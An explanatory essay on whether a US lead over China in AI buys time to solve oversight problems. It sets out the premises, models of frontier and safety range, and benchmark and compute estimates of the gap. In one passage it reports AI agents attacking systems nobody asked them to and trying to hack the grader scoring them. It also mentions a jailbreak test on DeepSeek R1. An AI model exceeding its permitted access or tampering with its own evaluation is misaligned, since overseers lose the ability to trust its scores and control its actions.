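# Does a lead in AI capability buy time to solve oversight problems?

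## What do a lead, oversight and bought time mean?

A lead in artificial intelligence (AI) is how far one developer's or state's best systems are ahead of a rival's. People usually measure it in months, as the time the rival would need to match what the leader has today. Many officials and AI companies, especially in the United States, think a country that is ahead can slow down later and use its lead to make its systems safe and set terms for others. Critics answer that the main difficulties of keeping AI under control do not shrink as AI improves, and that no leader has a long enough lead, or is willing enough to give it up, for the plan to work.

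Suppose a state's best AI is six months ahead of its only serious rival's. The AI writes most of the code for its own successor, and its engineers cannot confidently predict what that successor will do when nobody is checking. The government can let them press on and keep the six-month lead, or hold the work back while they learn to check the system, which lets the rival come closer. The lead gives the engineers more than enough time if they need two months, but only a quarter of the time if they need two years.

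On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and the heads of rival companies publicly agreed. The next day a reporter asked Donald Trump whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He added that winning would itself help with the risks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei also wants to keep the American lead. But he thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, and that developers can get this time without giving up the lead if they slow down together.

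### Oversight and alignment

Oversight is the ability of people and institutions to find out what an AI system is doing, judge whether it is acceptable, and correct or stop it. Any of these can fail while the others succeed. Suppose a bank has an AI agent rewrite its payment software. If the agent's logs leave out some of its steps, the staff cannot see everything it did. If the logs are complete but run to a hundred thousand lines, the staff may still be unable to judge whether a given change is harmless. Even if they find a back door, it will stay in the software unless managers accept the delay of removing it.

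AI companies already struggle to judge their models' work. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report that by May 2026 the company's model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code added to its codebase, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Human review then became a bottleneck. Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed change as well, and estimates that such a reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website. This helps, but somebody still has to judge the reviewer. Amodei describes a more hostile failure, an incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack into the "grader" that scored their performance. If they had succeeded,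 their developers would have been reading scores that the agents had tampered with.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) roughly defines a system as aligned with its users or designers if and only if it acts as they intend. Alignment is therefore a property of the system, while oversight is a capacity of the people around it. A system might be perfectly aligned even though its developers cannot confirm it. Another might have bad aims but do little harm because people watch it closely and can shut it off. In practice, alignment and oversight support each other. Developers shape a model partly by scoring its behaviour, so scorers who misjudge that behaviour will train in the wrong aims. A model with the right aims will also give its overseers honest reports.

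Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. Careful training is part of alignment, while looking inside and holding back are part of oversight. Holding back depends more on will and law than on technique, so extra months can improve the tools for inspecting a model, but time alone doesn't make a company act on what it finds.

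### Whose lead, and a lead in what?

The commentator Stefan Bauschard (2026) asks in *The Race to What?* which capabilities a "lead in AI" covers, how large the lead is, and how long it lasts. It also helps to distinguish a capability lead, which is an advantage in the AI systems themselves, from a compute lead, which is an advantage in the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run them.

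Leads in compute and capability can differ widely. Anthropic argued in a policy paper of May 2026 that democracies hold a "substantial lead in compute". According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China*, the paper cites a projection that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei would reach 4% of the total computing capacity of its American competitor Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. These percentages compare only the two chipmakers, so they leave out any Nvidia hardware that Chinese developers use. Yet Chinese laboratories remain close to the frontier, which Anthropic attributes partly to smuggled chips and to the use of American compute through data centres abroad. A follower can also narrow a capability lead by distillation, or training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. A compute lead has a separate value for a state that is considering slowing down, because it may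 remain after the state has let its capability lead shrink and could help the state pull ahead again.

A firm's lead also differs from a state's. The American lead is the joint product of competing AI firms, such as the six that signed the White House's voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight in September 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

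Suppose that firm A is one month ahead of firm B at home and seven months ahead of the nearest foreign rival, so the national lead is seven months. If A stops work for seven months to make its systems safe, B reaches the same dangerous capability one month after A would have, so A has bought only one month. Anthropic concedes that a single laboratory, itself included, could pause immediately, but that the main effect would be to change which laboratory is in front. Using the rest of the national lead requires all the leading domestic firms to act together. Amodei notes that some of this coordination is legally difficult and will need government support, which is one reason the president's answer in Ireland mattered.

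### How a lead becomes bought time

Bought time is the extra calendar time before dangerous capability arrives, which a leader gains by slowing down without being overtaken. A lead produces bought time only if the leader lets the rival come closer in exchange for time or resources devoted to safety, so a leader who continues at full speed gains none.

Under this definition, bought time cannot exceed the lead unless the rival slows down as well. Suppose the leader would reach some dangerous level of capability at time T₁ and the rival at time T₂, so that the lead is T₂ − T₁. The danger arrives when either of them reaches that level, so slowing only the leader can delay it until T₂ at the latest. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, calls slowing down in this way "burning a lead" and notes the same limit.

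How much a month is worth depends on how fast AI is progressing, which is why recursive self-improvement matters here. This is the use of AI to build better AI, in which each generation of systems helps to produce the next, so progress can accelerate. Favaro and Clark reserve the term for a system that could design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and wrote that Anthropic had not reached that point. Amodei uses it more loosely. He wrote in September 2026 that the process was starting across the industry and had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. Claude has improved quickly on one of Anthropic's standard tests, which is to make the training code for a small AI model run as fast as possible. Anthropic's best model achieved roughly a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and a newer one achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight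 hours to reach 4-fold. Such tests set the goal in advance, and Claude still lagged well behind people at choosing goals. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, finds empirical support for rapid movement towards fully automated AI research, but considers it much less clear how far this will accelerate capabilities.

Acceleration also puts direct pressure on oversight. As other parts of AI development speed up, human review becomes one of the steps that limit the overall pace, so a developer in a hurry has a constant reason to do less of it.

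### The capability frontier and the safety range

A simple picture helps to show when slowing down does any good. Carlsmith (2025), in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, places the power of AI systems on a single scale. A developer's capability frontier is the most powerful system it has developed or deployed so far. Its safety range extends up to the most powerful system it could develop or deploy safely. The task is to keep the frontier inside the range, and Carlsmith names three factors that decide whether a developer, or a whole civilisation, manages it:

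- Safety progress extends the range. It includes better control of a model's motivations and tighter limits on what a misbehaving model could do.
- Risk evaluation locates the frontier and the range, and forecasts where the next step in development will put them.
- Capability restraint holds the frontier back when the next step would carry it outside the range.

He compares the situation to an expedition into a dark cave where patches of slime give off poison gas when anyone touches them. Safety progress is a heat lamp that melts the slime safely, risk evaluation is a weak flashlight, and capability restraint is the ability to stand still until the way is clear. Standing still helps only if the explorers are also running the lamp.

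A made-up example illustrates the same point. Suppose the leader's frontier is at 100 points, its safety range extends to 106, and systems become able to cause a catastrophe at 130. At full speed, the frontier rises by 3 points a month and the range by 2. The frontier leaves the range after six months and reaches 130 in month 10, when the range is only at 126. The range reaches 130 in month 12. The leader therefore needs two more months, which a six-month lead easily covers. Suppose the leader slows its frontier to 2 points a month, to be on the safe side. The frontier now reaches 130 in month 15, when the range is at 136. A rival that started six months behind and never slowed reaches 130 in month 16. The leader has bought five months and is still one month ahead.

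All of this assumes that the safety range keeps growing by 2 points a month while the frontier slows. The table varies only that assumption.

| How the safety range grows | Range when the frontier reaches 130 at full speed (month 10) | Range when the frontier reaches 130 after slowing (month 15) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points a month | 126: 4 short | 136: 6 to spare |
| Not at all | 106: 24 short | 106: 24 short |
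| 2 points for every 3 points of frontier progress | 126: 4 short | 126: 4 short |
| 1 point a month, plus 1 for every 3 points of frontier progress | 126: 4 short | 131: 1 to spare |

If safety progress has stalled, the leader gives up five months of its lead and meets the same catastrophe later. In the third row, safety research advances only as fast as the frontier does, so slowing the frontier also slows safety research and the shortfall never changes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the reasoning behind this case as an argument that supporters of racing can use. Researchers need powerful systems to study, since findings about weak ones may not carry over, and powerful systems can also do some of the research. The fourth row, where part of the work needs better models and part just needs time, seems the most realistic. In that case slowing down helps, but by less than the simple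 calculation gives.

Self-improvement also changes how much time the leader needs. Suppose that from month 4 the leader's AI doubles the speed of its capability research, to 6 points a month, but doesn't speed up safety research. The frontier then reaches 130 in month 7 and the range still reaches it in month 12, so the leader needs five extra months instead of two. If AI also doubles the speed of safety research, the range reaches 130 in month 8 and the leader needs only one extra month. In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith describes these as two feedback loops, one driving capabilities and one driving safety, and argues that the safety loop must either outpace the capabilities loop or restrain it.

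Carlsmith also concludes that a developer that can exercise only limited restraint should save most of it for the period when its systems can greatly speed up safety work but can't yet overpower the people in charge. Amodei similarly argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of later models from the weak ones available then. Carlsmith acknowledges that people have good reason to doubt a developer that races toward dangerous capabilities and promises to slow down at the last moment.

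The picture leaves a lot out, as he acknowledges. Capability has many dimensions, safety comes in degrees, and a developer that could build a system safely may still choose to build it unsafely. Other developers have their own frontiers and safety ranges, so one leader's caution is not enough to make the world safe. The numbers above also assume that the leader knows where its safety range ends, and weak oversight would prevent it from knowing that. Suppose the range in the first example was actually at 96 when the leader believed it was at 106. The range would then reach 130 in month 17 instead of month 12. The leader would need seven extra months, one more than its whole lead, but would think it needed two.

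## What is the case that a lead buys time?

Amodei gave the newsletter ChinaTalk a short version of the argument in early 2025, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its strong R1 model. He suggested that if the United States were two years ahead of China, it could perhaps use six months of that lead to make its own systems safe and still be ahead. If the two countries were level, Americans would have to worry both that China's systems were unsafe and that China would use them to dominate the United States, and he saw no way out of that dilemma. He offered this as his best guess and said it might prove futile.

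Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. The leader has a lead over its nearest serious rival.
2. The lead survives while the leader slows down, so the rival doesn't catch up sooner than the leader planned.
3. The leader will spend the lead on safety.
4. The problems of oversight yield to time, so that months of extra work leave people better able to check and correct AI systems.
5. The time is enough to solve those problems before the rival reaches a dangerous level of capability.

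If all five premises are true, the leader can build powerful AI that it knows how to oversee before its rival builds powerful AI of any kind. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it were true, would give all five together only about a 33% chance. Supporters can accept a figure that low because they are comparing a lead with no lead, and they think the chances are much worse when neither state is ahead.

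Even then, the leader has dealt only with its own systems. In Amodei's example, China still reaches the same capability 18 months after the United States, perhaps with systems that nobody can oversee. Supporters differ on how much they expect a lead to reduce that risk.

### A modest version and an ambitious one

The modest version is only that a state needs a lead to be cautious, because without one, slowing down means losing. Opponents of American AI legislation had argued that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down, and Amodei told ChinaTalk that this was "absolutely correct". Someone could accept the modest version and still expect the leader to waste its lead, or expect oversight problems to remain unsolved however long people work on them.

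The modest version assumes that the rival will not slow down too. Amodei expected this because a single law can bind all the American companies, but no authority can bind both the United States and China. He thought truly convincing evidence of a danger to human civilisation might persuade both countries to hold back, but that nobody had such evidence yet.

In the ambitious version of this argument, a leader that stays far enough ahead can keep developing AI now and settle safety later, on its own terms. The lead gives it bargaining power as well as time. In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, described a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking machines among its members and deny them to adversaries. Membership would become steadily more attractive, and states would have to meet the coalition's standards to join. Ideally, the whole world would eventually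 belong. He thinks outsiders would have strong reasons to join. A country three years behind in AI, he writes, could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

### Aschenbrenner's margin for safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a fuller case in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI that could do AI research to set off an "intelligence explosion", in which systems might go from roughly human level to well beyond it within months. In one of the essays, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he treats the lead as the margin for error during that period. He argues that with a lead of only two months, the United States would have no margin and would race through its own intelligence explosion for fear of China's. With a two-year lead, it could "cash in" part of the lead for extra time.

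He gives two examples of cashing in. The leader might delay for six months in the middle of the explosion to get more assurance that its systems were safe, or it might keep going but move a large fraction of its computing power from capabilities to alignment research. A six-month delay would use up a quarter of a two-year lead, but it would leave a state with a two-month lead four months behind.

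Aschenbrenner thought the lead was vulnerable because security at American laboratories was so poor that China could easily steal their key algorithms, or even the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A rival that stole an automated AI researcher could start its own intelligence explosion and reach superintelligence first by taking less care. He therefore wanted the laboratories secured before anything else.

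He also argues against starting with a treaty. Arms control worked in the 1980s, he says, partly because the United States and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of nuclear weapons, so a government that cheated by building more would still have faced annihilation. If a few months' lead in AI could be decisive, a government might win by secretly breaking an agreement, and each side would expect the other to try. He therefore wants the United States to wait until it is clear that it will win, and then offer China and other adversaries a deal. They would accept safety norms and limits on the spread of dangerous technology, and in return the United States would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. His precedent is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, which offered help with civilian nuclear power and had American military strength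 behind it.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), the May policy paper that stressed the democracies' advantage in compute, argued that the United States and its allies should aim for a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, when the company expected AI to be transforming the economy and the balance of power. Anthropic estimated that the best American models were already at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, and thought the allies might lock in the larger lead if they acted promptly.

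In the first scenario they have done so. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. When an American laboratory releases a model with a major new capability in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030, which gives democracies "breathing room" to set rules and norms. American AI runs much of the world economy, and the United States has more leverage to win China's cooperation on AI governance and trade.

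In the second scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind, because distillation and access to American chips have continued. China has also adopted AI faster across its economy and armed forces. Its companies sell cheaper, slightly weaker systems around the world, especially in poorer countries, and its state hackers have got further into critical infrastructure.

Anthropic asks for three kinds of policy to bring about the first scenario:

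- Governments should stop chip smuggling, restrict Chinese access to advanced chips in foreign data centres, and tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. The US House of Representatives had voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close the data-centre loophole, but by May the Senate had not passed the bill.
- They should restrict access to American models and deter distillation, for instance by making clear in law that large-scale covert distillation is illegal and by helping laboratories share information about it.
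- They should promote exports of American AI hardware and models, so that Chinese suppliers find fewer customers.

Anthropic expects a lead won this way to last because a laboratory with more chips can run more experiments, find better algorithms and build stronger models, which then help to design their successors. The company cites an estimate that tighter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. The blogger Scott Alexander relies on a similar gap in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, which divides the race into compute, models and applications and puts America's advantage in compute at about tenfold and growing. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares Anthropic's confidence to religious dogma that ignores contrary evidence.

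Anthropic says that it supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, and that such talks are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead in capability. This is close to Aschenbrenner's view that a rival will negotiate when it knows it can't win, though Anthropic proposes dialogue during the competition and he expects the deal at the end of it.

In the first scenario, however, the lead is still growing in 2028, so the United States has not yet begun to use it. People can want a lead for reasons unrelated to slowing down. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, urged a Senate subcommittee to keep "as large of a lead as possible". His reasons were military security, economic strength and democratic values, not time for safety work. Some American officials who want a lead reject slowing down altogether.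 Support for staying ahead is therefore much broader than support for the argument that a lead buys time.

### Why supporters fear a close race

Many supporters add that caution is hardest in a close race. Anthropic expects companies in such a race to release models sooner and skip prudent tests. It also expects governments to avoid regulating, for fear of falling behind. With a comfortable lead, a company could delay a release by a month without letting a foreign rival overtake it, and a legislature could require the delay.

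They also worry about who would win. Authoritarian governments have always needed many people to watch and punish everyone else, and those people can refuse. Anthropic fears that powerful AI would remove this limit. Aschenbrenner imagines robotic police and soldiers that obey one leader perfectly, which would end the risk of a coup or popular uprising and could make a dictatorship permanent. He wants to preserve societies that can discover and correct their mistakes. He says he doesn't know what the right values are, and that his fear doesn't depend on Americans having better ones.

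Anthropic also cites evidence that a Chinese winner might be less careful. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested one version of DeepSeek's R1 with a common jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. The model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. However, this result concerns misuse by people, so it is weak evidence about whether either country's developers could keep control of a much more capable system.

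These fears make a lead more valuable, but also harder to give up in exchange for time. A leader that regards a Chinese victory as the worst possible outcome will want to keep a large part of its lead in reserve, and may accept more risk from its own AI systems rather than use that reserve to work on oversight.

### Holding the rival back or moving faster

A state can widen its lead by holding its rival back, for example with export controls, or by accelerating its own work, and the argument that a lead buys time can support either approach. Amodei told ChinaTalk that the United States would need to accelerate somewhat, but that the more it accelerated, "the less time you have to be careful". He preferred export controls because they widen the gap without reducing that time.

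In an invented example, the leader is due to reach a dangerous level of capability in 24 months and the rival in 30. Export controls could delay the rival by a year, or the leader could speed up by a year.

| Policy | Leader can reach the danger level | Rival reaches it | Lead | Latest date to which the leader can delay the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Month 24 | Month 30 | 6 months | Month 30 |
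| Export controls | Month 24 | Month 42 | 18 months | Month 42 |
| Acceleration | Month 12 | Month 30 | 18 months | Month 30 |

Both policies triple the lead, but only export controls move the last date. The leader that accelerated can slow down by up to 18 months, but the first 12 only return it to the schedule it would have followed with no policy. If it doesn't slow down, the danger arrives a year earlier than it would have on that schedule.

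Acceleration can still help if safety researchers need strong models to work on. A leader that sped up and then stopped just short of the danger level would have 18 months with such models, instead of 6 if it had done neither. But the leader with export controls would get the same 18 months, and its slower approach would also give researchers more time with each earlier generation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if AI improves twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use the systems at each level of capability before better ones replace them. They conclude that faster progress should leave less safety work done by the time AI reaches any given level.

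The example assumes that each policy affects only one side. But a faster leader may also speed up its rival by giving it better models to distil or steal. Controls may also become less effective over time. Amodei thought China would probably catch up in chips over 10 to 15 years, but he considered that almost irrelevant because he expected the critical period to fall between 2026 and 2030.

### What each premise has to establish

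A lead buys time only if the leader is ahead in the capabilities that make AI dangerous when it needs to slow down. A lead in May 2026 is only a rough guide to that. The date when the rival reaches those capabilities must also stay roughly the same. A leader planning six months of slower work needs to know that theft, distillation or a crash programme won't bring that date forward by six months.

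The argument assumes that the leader will choose to use its lead to slow down. Whoever can slow all the leading American laboratories would have to do so just when a few months of progress look most valuable. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could be militarily decisive during an intelligence explosion. If he is right, a six-month delay is an enormous thing to ask of a government.

Extra time helps with oversight only if it leaves people better able to see, judge and correct what AI systems do, including systems stronger than any they have studied so far. The time is enough only if the work fits into the part of the lead that the leader is willing to use. In Amodei's example, that part is a quarter. At that rate, the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for would allow three to six months of extra work, and an eight-month lead would allow two. By September 2026 Amodei was hoping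 for an extra year or two, which would require a lead of four to eight years at the same rate, unless rivals also slowed down.

The modest version requires much less than this, because it is only the claim that a state without a lead loses if it alone slows down. The ambitious version requires all five premises and a rival that accepts the leader's terms. To accept them, the rival would have to believe that it could no longer win and that a much stronger adversary would keep its promise to leave it alone.

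## How large and how secure is the US lead over China?

Estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models between two and nine months behind the best American ones. The lowest estimate comes from a Chinese developer's own tests. The highest is a forecast from late November, when the United States was cutting off Chinese access to American chips and models. Evaluators infer the lead in months from test scores, so the result depends heavily on which tests they choose.

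### From scores to months

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, into a single scale. A Chinese model's lag is the time since an American model first reached its score. OpenAI's o3 scored 147 in April 2025, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored about 145 in September, so Alibaba was about five months behind. Epoch AI found that the lag averaged seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025 and ranged from four to 14 months. American developers built every model that led the index in those years.

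The margins of error are wide. Epoch's range for Qwen3-Max ran from 140 to 153. A score of 140 would put the model roughly eight months or more behind, while 153 would put it ahead of every American model then on the market.

Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were on average four months behind closed ones. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so this gap is a fair proxy for the US lead over China, though it leaves out any closed Chinese models.

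The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and estimated that it was about eight months behind the leading US models. CAISI used a method from school testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. A model's chance of solving a task is σ(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability and difficulty match. CAISI fits the abilities and difficulties to all the results at once, giving equal weight to five fields. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had more than 12 times the odds of solving a given task.

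DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of only about two months. The individual scores show how both figures could come from the same model:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (competition mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, mostly secret) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
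| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language, secret) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

DeepSeek matched US models in mathematics and came close on well-known public tests, but was far behind on the secret ones. Developers may train on material that resembles public tests, deliberately or not, which raises scores without making the model equally good at other work. The secret tests may also happen to cover skills where Chinese models are weaker. CAISI is part of the US government, which could bias its evaluation, but it committed to its list of tests before seeing the results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on one of them to check that it was running the model properly.

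### Why the gap seemed to close and then opened again

For most of 2026, headlines reported that the US lead was vanishing. Stanford University's AI Index called the gap "effectively closed" in April because Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7% in March, according to Business Today (2026). ChinaTechNews.com (2026), in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at that level in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, gave a figure of about 3%.

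Such percentages are hard to interpret. Rogelberg (2026) notes that Stanford compared Arena scores, which come from people voting for the better of two models' answers. As with chess ratings, only the difference between two scores is meaningful. If the leading model had 1,500 points, a 2.7% gap would be about 40 points, and people would prefer its answer about 56% of the time. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would cut the gap to 1.6% without changing any votes. Votes on short chats are also weak evidence of which model could run a research project.

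The evaluation firm Artificial Analysis publishes its own index. *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026) reports that in late October Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 3 points behind the best American model on it. By 8 December no Chinese model was in the top ten, and the best of them, MiniMax-M4, was 18 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (Huxiu, 2026), which reported the December results, attributes part of the change to a new version of the index. Secret questions now carry 60% of the weight, and complex tasks in which a model works through many steps by itself carry 55% (the two groups overlap). The rest of the change came from new models. In little more than a month the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1, which widened the gap from 12 points to 18.

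A Chinese model can look close to the US frontier on one index and far behind on another. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro reached the level of a closed American model within 93 days on one index. On Artificial Analysis's index, it trailed the leaders by 11 or 12 points. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that the earlier Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of 35 benchmarks in Moonshot's own tests.

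For a government deciding whether to slow down, an overall score matters less than the gap in dangerous skills. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), two government institutes asked Kimi K3 to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. It never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so in about 20 cases. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. A model can therefore be well behind on average and still have some of the dangerous skills. The gap may also have changed quickly, since 박 reported in October that DeepSeek had come second overall in a cybersecurity evaluation.

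### The compute gap

America's advantage in computing power is much larger than its advantage in models. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the computing power of one of China's largest AI data centres, which Huawei runs in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units in satellite images and used the heat these could remove to estimate how much power the computers could draw. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside. The working buildings had the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a common reference chip, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028, and found only two other Chinese sites likely to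 match or slightly exceed it.

The national figures show a gap similar to the one between the two sites. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 6 million. Huawei's flagship chip has about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's, so Huawei's total output of computing power is roughly 4% of Nvidia's, in line with the figure Anthropic cited. Export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, and Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind Nvidia until 2030.

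China isn't short of buildings or electricity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China at the end of 2026, against 56 in the United States. That ratio is much closer than 25 to 1, partly because many data centres do ordinary computing and partly because Chinese chips do less per watt.

### Why so much compute has bought so small a lead

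Extra computing power brings diminishing returns. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 16 times as much computation to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used to train Kimi K2 Thinking, although it calls the OpenAI figure speculative. GPT-5 scored 150 and Kimi K2 Thinking 145. A developer that follows a few months behind also avoids some of the trial and error.

A country's total supply of chips also matters less than how many its best-equipped laboratory can gather. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas, projected that at the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China about 4.6 million. The largest American training runs then used about 100,000. China had far fewer chips in total, but enough for many runs of that size if it concentrated them. Harithas expects that concentrating chips will no longer be enough if a single frontier model needs millions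 of them, as some experts predict for 2030. The American lead in compute would then produce a larger lead in models.

That could happen sooner if AI systems do much of the research, because each one needs chips to run. Huxiu cites an estimate that OpenAI has more than 36 times as much compute as DeepSeek, and reports that an average OpenAI researcher now uses 5.7 working days of AI agents' time per day, up from 0.5. Another Chinese analysis, TMTPost's *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, also links the renewed American lead to self-improving AI, China's limited compute and shrinking opportunities for distillation.

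### How a follower catches up

Distillation is the most disputed way China catches up. Anthropic has described campaigns in which DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models", and added that American firms were helping to supply training data.

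Chinese officials defended distillation in talks that July as a standard technique, according to Reuters in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Developers everywhere use it, often on their own models. The same report quotes an unnamed American official who considered it the main reason for China's progress, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If distillation is the main reason, American companies could widen the lead by guarding their models better, but if it is a minor one, Chinese laboratories would keep most of their pace without it.

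Published research helps followers too. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and the much smaller OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Competitors can also learn from a product whose methods are secret. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it revealed little about how it had trained the model to reason at length before answering, but competitors learned that the approach worked. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, treat this as the most important recent example of how AI knowledge spreads.

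The same two law professors share Aschenbrenner's worry about state hackers. Theft of a model's weights would erase the lead in existing models overnight, faster than other kinds of leak. The thief would still need chips to run many copies and to train a successor, so the state that lost the weights could rebuild some of its lead if it had plenty of compute.

In November, the US government and American laboratories moved to block smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and distillation at the same time, according to the technology writer Michael Parekh in *AI* (2026). A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule addresses the same loophole as the House bill that had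 stalled in the Senate.

Parekh suggests that the American lead could grow to nine months, from between three and six, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives nine months as the upper figure. Unnamed sources in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas chips. These are predictions. The rule is too recent to have caused the gap between models that Artificial Analysis measured in early December, because developers had trained most of those models before the rule took effect.

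### Models that outsiders can't test

CAISI and other outside evaluators mostly compare released models, but a company's strongest internal model may be months ahead of anything it has released. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. Qwen3-Max is about five months behind o3 counting from the release, and about nine months behind counting from the announcement. If American companies hold their models back for longer than Chinese companies do, comparisons of released models understate the American lead.

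Secrecy could also hide Chinese progress. CSIS argues that China has good reasons to conceal breakthroughs and large clusters of chips until it is ready, and that the United States might discover them one or two years late. Chinese companies have released strong models quickly and often published their weights, which suggests that the US lead is larger among unreleased models. But a president considering a slowdown would have to rely on intelligence about the models that matter most. If that intelligence put the US lead at six months, give or take four, the actual lead could be as short as two months.

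Unreleased models are harder to distil because outsiders can't query them. A company can also use them to speed up its own research, so they may be the part of its lead that is hardest to imitate and most valuable to steal.

### American companies are closer to each other

The gaps between the leading American companies are shorter than the gap between the two countries. Google's Gemini 3 Pro overtook OpenAI's GPT-5 on Epoch's index in November 2025, about three months after GPT-5's release, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 matched GPT-5 within another week. A year later the gaps were even shorter. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and its record score of 174 was 5 points above that of OpenAI's best model. On 17 November Epoch reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that OpenAI's newest model roughly tied Fable 5.2.

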